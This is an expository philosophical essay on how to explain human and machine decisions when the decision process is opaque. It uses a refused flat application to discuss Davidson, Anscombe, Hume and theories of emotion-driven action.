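# Explaining why people and machines acted as they did when the decision process is hidden

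## What counts as explaining an act, and when is a decision opaque?

To explain an act is to say why someone did it. Philosophers of action study what such an explanation consists of, and moral philosophers study why it matters, since it often settles whether the person deserves blame or has an excuse. People often cannot say how they came to a decision, although traditional ethical thought mostly assumed that the person who acted could explain the act. It is also doubtful, for different reasons, that the computer programs now involved in decisions about credit, housing and medical care can explain what they do. An *opaque decision process* is one whose actual workings the agent, the observers, or both cannot inspect or understand.

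In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a flat at two branches of a letting agency. Her income is modest and her postcode is in a poor area. At one branch, a letting officer reads her form, asks her a couple of questions and refuses her. At the other, a program trained on the records of past tenants scores the same form, and the branch refuses her because the score is too low. When she asks why, the officer says the rent was too high for her income, and the other branch sends a letter citing "affordability". Both answers may be true, but the officer may have based the decision on her postcode without noticing, and the other branch may put "affordability" in every refusal letter, whatever lowered the score. The applicant cannot tell whether either answer gives the real reason, and possibly nobody at the agency can either.

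### Three senses of "reason"

The applicant who asks for the reason could mean any of three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way revised in August 2024, distinguishes them by the questions they answer. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved the agent. A *motivating reason* is the consideration the agent acted on. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why the act happened, including facts the agent never considered.

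Alvarez and Way illustrate the difference between favouring an act and motivating it with a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours it. If the Chancellor introduces it for the sake of children's health, the same consideration both favours the tax and motivates her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax would be just as good, and her spokesman could cite accurate obesity figures to defend it, but those figures would have nothing to do with why she acted.

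Shakespeare's Othello is the standard case for separating the reason that motivates an act from the reason that explains it. Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is not, so no normative reason favours the killing, and it is hard to see how infidelity could have favoured it anyway. The supposed infidelity itself motivates Othello, since he deliberates about Desdemona and what he thinks she has done, and hardly at all about his own beliefs. The fact that he believes her unfaithful explains the killing. Since only the belief is real, the two cannot be the same reason. Philosophers disagree over whether a falsehood can be a reason at all, and some prefer to call it an apparent reason. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* adds that Othello's jealousy also helps to explain the killing, although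 he did not see his jealousy as a reason to kill her.

The killing is thus intelligible and wholly unjustified. An act can also have a good justification that played no part in the agent's thinking. Alvarez and Way borrow an example from the philosopher Julia Markovits: Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner without loss of life after its engines lost all thrust. The danger to the passengers was plainly a reason for what he did, yet he said afterwards that he had not been thinking about it, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. In the letting case, the ratio of rent to income may be a sound reason for refusing, and if so it can justify the refusal even though the officer refused because of the postcode. An applicant who hears only about the ratio may learn that the refusal was defensible, but not why it happened.

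### What makes an explanation ethical

Most explanations of what people do have no moral interest. An explanation matters morally when it bears on how others should treat the agent or the person affected, such as whether to blame the agent or accept an excuse, whether to trust the agent again, and how to repair the harm. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) traces the whole worry about "black box" computing to the practice of asking for such explanations. Someone who asks why a bank's computer turned down a credit card application wants a justification in terms of reasons, not just a list of causes, because the decision may rest on criteria that discriminate unfairly.

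Blame is the clearest case, because the law has worked out in detail how blame depends on what the agent believed. Müller's example is the runner Oscar Pistorius, who in 2013 shot his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp, through a closed toilet door. He admitted firing on purpose but said he had mistaken her for a burglar. The courts had to decide what he believed and what he should have known. They first convicted him of culpable homicide, for negligence, and later of murder, because they found that he had intended to kill whoever was behind the door. The verdicts differed because the courts explained the same act differently.

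Excuses differ from justifications, a point the older encyclopedia entry takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Suppose a host serves guests a poisoned cake. If the host could not have known about the poison, serving the cake was still wrong, but the host has an excuse. If the host knew that the guests were psychopaths about to kill the host's family, poisoning them may have been right, and the host has a justification. An observer who saw only the poisoned cake and the dead guests could not tell which case it was.

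Credit depends on motive too. Alvarez and Way describe someone who runs into a burning house to save a child in the hope of praise and a reward. The rescuer does the right thing but deserves no praise. The neighbours would arguably also be unwise to rely on such a person when no one is watching, so trust calls for an explanation as much as blame does.

The explanation matters to the applicant mainly because it determines how the agency should put things right. If the officer misread her payslip, the agency should correct the figure and decide again. If the officer went by the postcode, correcting the figure won't help, and the agency owes her a new decision on other grounds. It may owe the same to earlier applicants from her street.

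People give such explanations in three main ways. A *reasons explanation* cites the agent's motivating reasons, e.g. the officer refused because the rent was too high for the applicant's income. A *sentiment explanation* cites a feeling or emotion the agent acted from, e.g. she refused because the applicant's address made her uneasy. A *narrative explanation* makes the act intelligible by placing it in a sequence of events or a life. For example, a tenant from the same street left last winter owing four months' rent, the officer's manager held her responsible, and she has turned down similar applicants ever since. All three explanations could be true of the same refusal.

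### To whom a decision is opaque

Whether a decision is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. It says that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes an element to be something like a step between input and output. It is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final result. Different people therefore need to know different elements. If a program estimates the risk of a loan from income, age and home address, a bank teller needs to know what kind of information goes in each box and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the program needs to know the internal quantities it computes from that information to estimate the risk.

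A decision process may be opaque to the agent whose process it is. The letting officer who went by the postcode without noticing would sincerely cite the income if asked for her reason. The letting program is another example, if we grant for the moment that it is an agent. It computes a score from a form, but nothing in it represents how it computed the score.

A process may also be opaque to observers, even when the agent or its operator knows how the decision was made. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, remarked in the 1960s that drivers would prefer traffic lights to a policeman on point duty. According to Wilks (2019), in *A moral companion*, Michie thought drivers could trust the light to be fair, whereas the policeman might have motives they could not see. Similarly, a bank may tell a customer only that "the system has decided", although its staff could find out why. Müller calls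 this "shallow opacity" and treats it as a matter of power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a similar pattern, "proprietary opacity", in which operators conceal workings that others could have understood. Disclosure removes this sort of opacity, at least for people who can understand what the operator discloses. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, lists technical illiteracy as a separate source of opacity, alongside deliberate secrecy and the characteristics of machine learning.

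A decision process can also be opaque because it is too complex for anyone to follow, even when every part of it is open to view. Developers of a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a great many numerical connections, can usually read the value of every connection. But as Zednik points out, the values interact in such complex ways that developers learn almost nothing from reading them about how a particular input becomes a particular output. The AI company Anthropic, in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, writes of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The human example is the brain. Wilks calls it almost an axiom of cognitive science that nobody could work out what a machine is doing from its machine code or its firing circuits, and thinks the same would hold if we had a person's "brain code".

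*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because a given user lacks the skill to understand them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human can understand them. The phrase "in principle" needs some care. Humphreys calls elements that a person cannot possibly know *essentially* opaque, but Zednik notes that this impossibility is practical, because it depends on limited time, money and computing power. Better methods of analysis can therefore reduce essential opacity, but whether they will ever eliminate it for the brain or a large network is an open question.

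### Are people and machines alike opaque?

Wilks, who worked for decades on artificial intelligence and language, uses these comparisons to support a broader claim. He begins with the philosopher John Gray, whose book *Straw Dogs* (2002) argued that professional discussions of ethics have little to do with how people act. The textbooks describe agents who apply rules or add up consequences. Gray's people do neither. They resemble Lao Tzu's wise man, who sees a situation and acts rightly without choosing. Wilks concludes that human action is as opaque as much machine decision making, above all that of programs built by machine learning. He also concludes that both need ethical explanation. Courts already supply it for people, in the everyday vocabulary of motives and desires, and Wilks expects that they may have to do so for automated cars and medical robots. (His own proposal is a separate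 explanatory program, the *moral orthosis*.)

The claim that people and machines are *equally* opaque is the weaker half of Wilks's argument. Wilks supports it with Gray's picture of action and with the views of Freud and Daniel Dennett, who held for very different reasons that introspection is no guide to people's real motives. None of this measures opacity, and if opacity depends on who is trying to understand the decision, there may be no single comparison between humans and machines. The officer and the program are about equally opaque to the applicant, but not to someone with full access. The program's developers can run it again on the same form with a different postcode and see whether the score changes, while nobody can repeat the officer's decision in this way. However, one can ask the officer what she was thinking, and her answer is evidence even if it is sometimes wrong.

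Both decisions need explaining, regardless of how they compare, because the applicant has lost the flat in either case. It is less clear whose act needs explaining. Müller does not expect an AI system to explain its reasoning, which he thinks would take far more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems. He argues that people want the humans who use the system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. For Müller, then, the second branch has to explain why it relied on the score, whereas Wilks would have the program's own decision explained as well. The two demands are compatible, and neither settles whether a machine should meet a higher standard of explanation than a person.

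Wilks only partly agrees with Gray. He calls Gray's position circular, because people do not act at random and so there must be some causal explanation of what they do. "Incomplete" would be fairer, because Gray describes what acting is like but leaves out what produces it. Wilks illustrates this gap well by comparing action with speech and sight. People do not know how they speak or see, yet AI researchers have spent fifty years proposing mechanisms that would produce roughly the same results.

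However, an act can have a cause without being done for a reason. Alvarez and Way adapt an example from Warren Quinn, in which someone turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so and sees nothing in favour of doing it. The disposition causes the act, and a physiologist might one day explain it completely, but the person does not seem to be acting for a reason. Wilks mentions the character in André Gide's 1914 novel who pushes a stranger out of a train for no reason at all. That push presumably had causes too. So the argument against Gray shows that there are explanatory reasons for what people do, but leaves open how often there are motivating ones. The same gap exists at the second branch. Even if the developers proved that the postcode lowered the applicant's score, that would not settle whether the postcode was, in any sense, the program's reason for refusing her.

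Wilks takes a further distinction from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 2008 that "machine ethics" can mean two things. One is trying to get machines to make the sort of decisions that count as ethical when people make them. The other, in the words Wilks quotes, is "the modeling of the reasoning processes people use", or that idealised people might use, to reach ethical conclusions. Wilks renames these the ethical decision-making problem and the ethical explanation problem. The distinction is useful because solving one problem does not solve the other. For example, a letting program might accept and refuse exactly the applicants that a scrupulous officer would, without anyone being able to say why.

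The new name for McDermott's second meaning nevertheless changes its content. A model of ethical reasoning shows how someone could get from the facts of an application to a refusal. It explains the officer's refusal only if she reasoned that way, and she probably did not if the picture of human action that Wilks borrows from Gray is right. In that case, the model offers a possible justification, or an *after-the-fact explanation*, which someone constructs after the decision has been made. A *faithful explanation* cites what actually made the difference to the decision. Giving one here would require evidence about this officer and this refusal.

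## How do an agent's reasons explain what it did?

The letting officer says she refused the applicant because the rent was too high for the applicant's income. Her answer makes the refusal understandable, but it is also a claim about how she made up her mind, and that claim can be false even if she is right about the rent and the income. The most influential account of what the word "because" adds is "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

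### Davidson's account: an attitude, a belief and a cause

Davidson holds that to explain an act, we have to say what about it appealed to the agent, because saying only that it appealed to her explains nothing. He thinks such an explanation requires two mental states. One is a *pro attitude*, which is any kind of leaning towards acts of a certain sort. The other is a belief that the act is of that sort. He calls the pair the agent's *primary reason*.

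Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, economic prejudices, social conventions and passing urges. A person can have one without judging that the act is worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes, even when he gives in, that it is worth doing.

If the officer's answer is true, her primary reason combines a desire to let flats only to people who can pay for them with a belief that this applicant could not. She mentions only the belief because listeners can infer the desire. Most everyday explanations similarly leave out either the desire or the belief.

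A primary reason explains an act only under a particular description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one act. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. Likewise, "refusing someone who could not afford the rent" and "refusing someone from a poor area" may describe a single refusal, and a reason that explains it under the first description may not explain it under the second.

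Many philosophers in 1963 thought that a reason explains an act just by redescribing it to fit a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe acts, but he thinks the most important part of the explanation is causal. His example is the sentence "He exercised and he wanted to reduce and thought exercise would do it", where "reduce" means lose weight. It could be true of a man who exercised only to please a friend. To turn the first "and" into "because", Davidson says, we have to add that the primary reason caused the act.

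### Two reasons for one refusal

The argument for adding a cause is clearest when the agent has more than one reason. The officer has read the whole form, so she knows the applicant's income and postcode. She wants tenants who can pay and believes this applicant cannot. Suppose she would also rather not let to people from a certain street, and knows the applicant lives there. Each attitude, with its matching belief, is a complete primary reason for refusing, and each makes the refusal intelligible.

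She may nevertheless have refused because of the income alone, the postcode alone, or both. She had both reasons in all three cases, so something other than having them must determine which she acted on. Davidson argues that she acted on whichever reason or reasons caused her to refuse.

Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, points out that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation. Davidson challenges anyone who disagrees to find something other than a cause that could make a reason the one an agent acted on. He does not prove that nothing else could, so the strength of his argument depends on how weak the alternatives are.

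In a later essay on weakness of will, Davidson argued that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. The officer might regard income as the only respectable ground for refusing anybody and still refuse because of the street. This gives us grounds for not trying to identify the reason behind an action by asking which reason was better.

We also can't always take the agent's word for why it acted. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive led to the act, particularly as one is much more pleasant to admit. Davidson still thinks that people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence, and that this is compatible with those reasons being causes.

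An opaque decision process does most damage to a reasons explanation when we have to choose between possible reasons. An outsider can construct both of the officer's primary reasons without knowing how she decided, using only the form, some knowledge of what she wants and believes, and a little ingenuity. But choosing between them depends on what went on while she was deciding. If nobody can find that out, the refusal still makes sense, but an explanation that cites the wrong reason sounds just as good as one that cites the right one.

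Davidson's opponents argued that reasons cannot be causes, because causes require laws and no law predicts what people with given beliefs and desires will do. Davidson replied that someone who watches a rock break a window can be certain of the cause without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover a cause and its effect, but it may describe them in quite different terms, perhaps neurological or chemical ones. This is a good defence, but it adds to the difficulty, because even a complete physical record of the officer's decision might contain nothing that anyone could recognise as "the income" or "the postcode".

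Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that describing reasons as causes does not tell us how we determine which reasons people act on. That is correct, but Davidson's claim is about what makes one explanation true and the other false. Someone can know what would make a statement true and still be unable to check it, which is roughly the applicant's position.

### When a reason causes an act in the wrong way

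Davidson found a problem with his own account. His 1973 essay "Freedom to Act" describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His wish and his belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the wish, so he seems to meet both of Davidson's conditions. Yet he never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

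Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Some chains deviate outside the agent, after he has acted. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise sends wild pigs charging at the man, and they trample him to death. We might handle this case by requiring events to roughly follow the gunman's plan. That requirement does not obviously help with the climber, because his case goes wrong before he has done anything. Davidson considers adding that the wish and belief must first make the climber *want* to loosen his hold. But then we would have to say how the wish and belief must cause that want, and how the want must cause the movement, and either step could also be deviant.

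Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an act. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends this pessimism and argues that the problem affects every theory that defines or explains action by a causal link between attitudes and bodily movements.

The same problem can arise with the officer. Suppose she wants to keep out people from the applicant's street and is ashamed of wanting it. Her shame flusters her, she leaves a digit off the income when she types it in, and the agency's software rejects the application. Her wish caused the refusal she wanted, but she made a typing error rather than turning the applicant away for living on that street. An investigator who proved that the address set off this chain of events would still have to show that it worked as the officer's *reason*. A cause seems to be necessary for a reasons explanation, if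 Davidson is right, but it is not sufficient.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) starts from a question people ask about an act, rather than from something that comes before the act and produces it. She proposes that intentional acts are those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense, one in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social".

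Some replies show that the question "Why?" does not apply, such as "I did not know I was doing that" or a reply that gives only a cause, as in Anscombe's example "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but says there is little to report, and Anscombe says the same of "I don't know why I did it." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, replies that show an act to be intentional may mention something future ("To end the war"), interpret the act ("Out of curiosity"), or cite something past as grounds for doing good or harm to someone ("They attacked us first").

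Anscombe also holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The officer doesn't need to watch her own hand to know that she is signing a refusal. Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge* and illustrates it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists have butter but the man comes home with margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he did and the detective's is in what he wrote. An agent's knowledge of an intentional act is like the shopper's list, because it guides what happens instead of recording it. This knowledge covers purposes as well as movements. A man at a pump knows that he is moving his arm to pump water, and pumping water to supply the house.

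This explains the climber's case well. If he says "I was unnerved", then like the person who was startled into knocking over the cup, he has named what Anscombe calls a mental cause. She distinguishes mental causes from motives, which she does not consider causes of any kind.

Her account has more trouble with the officer's two reasons. Kietzmann draws an answer to Davidson's challenge from it. She says the reason the agent acted on is the one that figures in her practical knowledge, while any others are reasons she merely had. If the officer knows that she is refusing the applicant to avoid unpaid rent, the income was her reason. This works well when agents are clear about why they are acting. But Kietzmann raises the case of Adrian, who gives money to a friend in difficulty and sincerely believes he is doing it to help her, when in fact he wants to appear generous to others and to himself.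 An officer who goes by the postcode without noticing is mistaken about her reason in much the same way.

If someone asked the officer why she was turning people away for living on that street, she could honestly reply that she did not know she was doing so. On Anscombe's approach, her act was therefore not intentional under that description, although she refused the applicant deliberately. The postcode would be an explanatory reason for the refusal but not a motivating one. That seems right, but it does not clear her of responsibility or help anyone else find out whether the postcode influenced her. Anscombe asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. Her example is a man who knows that the water he is pumping is poisoned and says that he was only doing his job. If saying so were enough, the officer could make the postcode irrelevant by denying that it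 mattered.

To deal with people like Adrian, Kietzmann turns to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In his later work, von Wright holds that the effective reason is the one that best makes sense of the act, given the agent's own view of it and what else we know of her life and character. Normally the agent's answer settles which reason that was. But if the officer has often let flats to people on the same income from other streets, and never to anyone from this one, an outsider could reasonably insist that the postcode was the effective reason.

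This is a convincing description of how people judge each other's motives. But von Wright also denies that there is any independent fact, such as a cause, for the best interpretation to match. On his view, if the officer comes to accept the outsider's interpretation, she makes a new connection between her reason and her act rather than discovering an old one. This is hard to accept from the applicant's point of view, because she wants to know why the officer refused her on the day, before anyone had begun interpreting the refusal. The officer's record also seems persuasive precisely because it suggests that an applicant from another street would have got the flat. Davidson could use the record too, since it is evidence about what made the difference.

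Other opponents of causal accounts accept that they need to meet the challenge. Fritts's *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* offers a non-causal account meant to connect an agent's reasons with both what she actually does and what she ought to do. An explanation that only makes the refusal look sensible does not supply the connection, whatever it turns out to be.

### Are reasons in the mind or in the world?

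Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind. Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez think motivating reasons are not states of mind, whether or not reasons are causes. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of ‘belief’*, traces the mistake to the word "belief", which can mean either someone's believing something or the thing believed. She imagines giving money to a cousin who says he needs it for his rent, then finding out that he wanted it for a plasma television. It turns out to be false that he needed the money, but it is still true that she believed he did. Since she has discovered that she was motivated by something false, she must have been motivated by his supposed need and not by her believing in it.

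One objection is that the cousin's need could not have moved her unless she believed the cousin was in need. Alvarez replies that, similarly, I cannot pay for my shopping unless I have money, but I pay with the money and not with my having it.

Dancy also argues that it must be possible to act for a good reason, one that really favours the act. The fact that the cousin cannot pay his rent favours helping him, and that fact is not a mental state of the giver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only a minority now hold the once-dominant view that motivating reasons are mental states.

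Mistaken agents such as Othello are harder for this view to explain, because they have no fact to act on. Dancy accepts that a falsehood can be someone's reason for acting, and can even explain the act. Alvarez holds that a false belief can motivate someone but is only an apparent reason, which is no more a reason than a fake Vermeer is a Vermeer. She also holds that only truths can explain. If a woman gave money to a cousin who lied about needing it, she did so because she *believed* he needed it, not because he needed it.

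This distinction matters when an agency tells people why it refused them. "We refused you because your income is too low" implies that the income is too low. "We refused you because we believed your income was too low" doesn't imply this, and an applicant whose payslip was misread can see at once what to dispute.

It does not settle which of two reasons the officer acted on. The modest income and the postcode are both facts, she knew both, and she may have taken both to count against the applicant. Alvarez sets aside acts done for several reasons, and also people who misreport their reasons, such as Albert, who says he went to the library for a book when he went because Helen was there. *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez, 2009) comes closer, describing a motivating reason as something the agent took to favour the act and "what played a role in his deciding" to do it. We need the second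 half of that description to choose between the income and the postcode, and Davidson was asking what it is for a reason to play that role.

Dancy rejects Davidson's argument, and Alvarez says that philosophers need to rethink the debate about causes. But their view of what reasons are does not rule out a causal answer. One could say, as Alvarez would, that the applicant's income moved the officer to refuse, and add that it did so because her belief about the income caused the refusal.

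### What would have happened otherwise

Someone who explains an action by the agent's reasons is committed to a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the officer refused because of the income, she would not have refused had she thought the income high enough, all else being equal. Philosophers call such a claim a *counterfactual*. Davidson's account leads naturally to such claims, because he holds that causes depend on laws, and laws support counterfactuals.

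The counterfactual has to be about what the officer believed the income to be. Suppose she misread the payslip and refused even though the real income was adequate. Income may still have played a part in her decision. To find out, we need to know what she would have done if she had read the figure correctly.

The applicant's income or address might explain the officer's decision, so we can ask two questions. Would the decision have changed if the applicant had a higher income and the same address? Would it have changed if they had the same income and lived elsewhere? Assuming nothing else about the officer or the form changes, the answers can combine in four ways.

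| Higher income, same street | Same income, different street | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Refused | The income made the difference |
| Refused | Accepted | The postcode made the difference |
| Accepted | Accepted | The refusal depended on both together |
| Refused | Refused | Either was enough, or something else was |

In the first two rows, the test picks out one of the two reasons, as Davidson's argument requires. In the third row, neither reason was enough alone, so an answer that mentions only the income is incomplete.

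Even a clear counterfactual result does not show that the officer acted for the reason in question. The climber would have kept hold of the rope if he had not wished to be rid of the weight, but that wish was not his reason for letting go. Many other counterfactuals about the officer are true but irrelevant to his reasons. For example, he would not have refused the applicant if the form had got lost in the post.

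The last row is the more serious problem, and it can arise in different ways. The officer may have weighed the income and the address together, when either would have been enough to make her refuse. Or she may have read the income first and decided to refuse without reading the address, which would also have made her refuse. In the second case, only the income caused the refusal. But in both cases the applicant would still have been refused the flat with a higher income, so the test wrongly implies that the income was not a reason.

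Imagining the case without either reason helps a little. If the officer would then have accepted the applicant, at least one of the reasons probably led to the refusal, but we still do not know which. We could also ask whether, if the income had been better, she would have refused at the same moment, before she turned the page. If she stopped at the income, she would instead have read on and refused a minute later, which would identify the income as the cause. But answering this question requires knowing the order in which she read and decided, and nobody knows that when the process is hidden.

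So the test fails in some of the cases that made Davidson look for a cause. The commitment behind it still matters to the applicant. If the officer says only that the income was too low, the applicant will assume that a better-paid job would have got her the flat. That is false if the postcode alone would have led the officer to refuse, even if she actually refused because of the income. To avoid misleading the applicant, the officer would have to add that she would have refused anyway, which she can do only if she knows it.

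## When does a feeling explain an act?

If pressed further, the letting officer might stop talking about income and say that something about the applicant's address made her uneasy. That would be a sentiment explanation, but it is not obvious how her unease would explain the refusal. It could have caused her to refuse without giving her any reason to, as a fright makes someone knock over a cup. It could have worked through what she wanted and believed, in which case Davidson's account of reasons already covers it. Or a feeling may be able to explain an act in a way that differs from both.

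### Hume's two claims

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume made two claims about feeling that are easy to confuse. He claimed that reason alone never moves anyone to act, which is about the agent, in this case the officer. He also said that moral distinctions, such as that between virtue and vice, come from feeling. This second claim concerns whoever judges what the officer did, such as a friend of the applicant who hears about the refusal and is indignant.

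In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. Reasoning can trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects, but neither influences someone who does not care about the result. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes, and without that desire he would not care about the total. Hume adds that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. Since reason, which he calls "the slave of the passions", supplies no impulses, it cannot restrain a passion either, and what people call a struggle between reason and passion is really a struggle between passions.

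The officer's sums about rent and income would therefore never produce a refusal unless she cared about unpaid rent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume's "passions" include desires as well as what we now call emotions, and some are so calm that people confuse them with reason. His claim about action requires only that the officer wanted something, so an emotion need not explain her refusal.

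In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume considers a man who is asked why he exercises. The man would say that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he could give no reason, because he does not hate it for the sake of anything else. He might instead say that he needs his health to work, that he works for money and that money buys pleasure, but he could give no reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume argues that such a chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so people must desire some things for their own sake, because those things agree with human feeling.

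The officer's chain might be just as short. She refused because she thought the applicant could not pay. She worries about arrears because her manager blames her for them, and she hates being blamed. If someone asked why she hates it, she probably could not say, and that would not make her explanation suspicious.

The argument shows that a chain of reasons for acting comes to an end, but it is less clear that the chain ends in a feeling. An opponent could say that the man hates pain because pain is bad, and that he recognises this by reason even though he cannot derive it from anything more basic. Hume would presumably reply that recognising that pain is bad would move nobody who did not already mind it. But that reply repeats his claim that reason alone moves nobody to act, so the chain does not independently support that claim.

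To support the claim about morality, Hume asks what makes ingratitude wrong. One person has done good to another and gets ill will in return. We can use reason to establish both facts and see that they are opposed, but returning good for ill involves the same opposition and is often admirable. A young tree that outgrows and destroys its parent has the same relation to it as the emperor Nero had to the mother he murdered, but nobody blames the tree. Hume concludes that the wrongness comes from the disapproval spectators feel once they know all the facts.

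One can accept either claim without the other. Someone might think reason alone shows that the refusal was unfair and still agree with Hume that nobody acts fairly without wanting to. Even if the officer's unease explains the refusal, that doesn't settle whether the refusal was wrong.

### Acts with no further purpose

Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view, familiar from Davidson, that a desire and a belief explain every intentional act. Emotions have no special place in this view. Rosalind Hursthouse challenged it in 1991 with acts she called *arational*. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) lists her examples, which include kicking a door in anger, jumping up and down for joy and covering one's face in the dark out of shame. In the most discussed example, Jane hates Joan and gouges the eyes out of Joan's photograph.

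Hursthouse holds that most acts of this kind are intentional but not done for a reason, and that the agent would not have done them without the emotion. Jane knows what she is doing and wants to do it, but she does not believe that it will achieve anything else she values. Hursthouse considers whether Jane acted to express her hatred or to get some pleasure. People sometimes have such purposes, as when a parent ruffles a child's hair to show affection. Often they have none, and then, Hursthouse says, the fact that the agent was in the grip of the emotion "explains the action as much as anything else does".

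Hursthouse does not extend this to everything people do from emotion. She accepts that someone who runs from a bull in fear wants to stay alive and believes that running will help. Refusing an applicant out of unease is more like running from the bull, because it keeps away whatever caused the unease. The officer would be closer to Jane if she kept crossing out the address on the form until her pen tore the paper. So even if Hursthouse is right about Jane, the officer may still have had a purpose in refusing the applicant.

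### Can a belief and a desire explain what Jane did?

The philosopher Michael Smith replied that Hursthouse had overlooked an obvious belief and desire. Jane wanted to gouge the eyes out of the photograph, and she believed that what she was doing would achieve this. Smith thinks such a pair makes her movements an act rather than a mere happening. But he admits that this explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying", because it leaves out why anyone would want to do that. To explain the desire, he adds the emotion, which by definition disposes people to think, want and do various things. Adam Kovach and Craig De Lancey objected that the emotion then explains the act by itself, and the belief and desire are superfluous.

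Goldie (2000), in *Explaining expressions of emotion*, keeps the belief and desire but looks for a deeper explanation in a wish. It is easy to understand why hatred would make Jane want to scratch out Joan's eyes, but harder to understand why it would make her want to damage a photograph of Joan. Goldie suggests that civilised standards rule out attacking Joan, so Jane imagines doing it and attacks the photograph. This explains the attack on the photograph well, although people imagine many things without acting them out. It does not explain why someone would kick a table, which doesn't represent anything. As Scarantino and Nielsen point out, Goldie concedes that in such cases there may be little to say except that the person was in the grip of the emotion.

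Scarantino and Nielsen object more generally to explaining emotional acts by beliefs and desires. They imagine a widower, John, who rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief, and then a second version in which he does it because he has a fetish for the clothes and feels no grief. In both versions he wants to roll around in the clothes and believes he is doing so. This belief and desire therefore cannot be what makes the first an act of grief. Some emotional acts also continue after they have achieved their apparent purpose. A man enraged by a dog that attacked his daughter may go on shooting it long after it is dead. If he were shooting only because he wanted to kill it, he would stop when it died.

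Yip argues in *Emotions as Modulators of Desire* that emotions work by changing the strength of people's desires. In Yip's example, a tiger escapes at a circus, and two men want to avoid being eaten. Both have learned from a documentary to move slowly and not look the tiger in the eye. One panics, stares at the tiger and runs wildly. The other, a soldier whose training has rid him of fear, walks calmly to the exit. On Yip's account, fear gives the first man an overpowering desire to move away from the tiger. This is different from his desire to be safe, and the two may conflict if the exit is behind the tiger. The stronger desire takes up his attention and cuts short his thinking, so he forgets where the nearest exit is. The fear also makes him tremble, but it does this directly rather than through a desire.

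Yip also answers the complaint that Smith invents a desire to fit each act. People acquire some of the desires that go with their emotions while growing up, so we can check a claim about how someone acquired such a desire against that person's history. Jane may have learned as a girl that hitting people was unacceptable, and a desire to attack pictures may have come to accompany her anger without her working out that it was a safe substitute. The same approach could cover the man with the dog, if his rage gave him a desire to shoot that outlasted his desire for the dog to be dead.

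Other philosophers think that emotions explain acts without beliefs and desires. Sabine Döring holds that the feeling itself supplies the motive. On her account, grief presents a death as a loss. The mourner cannot undo the loss, so grief often gives the mourner no goal, but its felt quality leads the mourner to act anyway. Scarantino and Nielsen ask why a feeling should lead to action, since someone can feel the breeze from a ceiling fan without any inclination to act. They conclude that Döring has replaced one unexplained explainer, the emotion, with another, the feeling.

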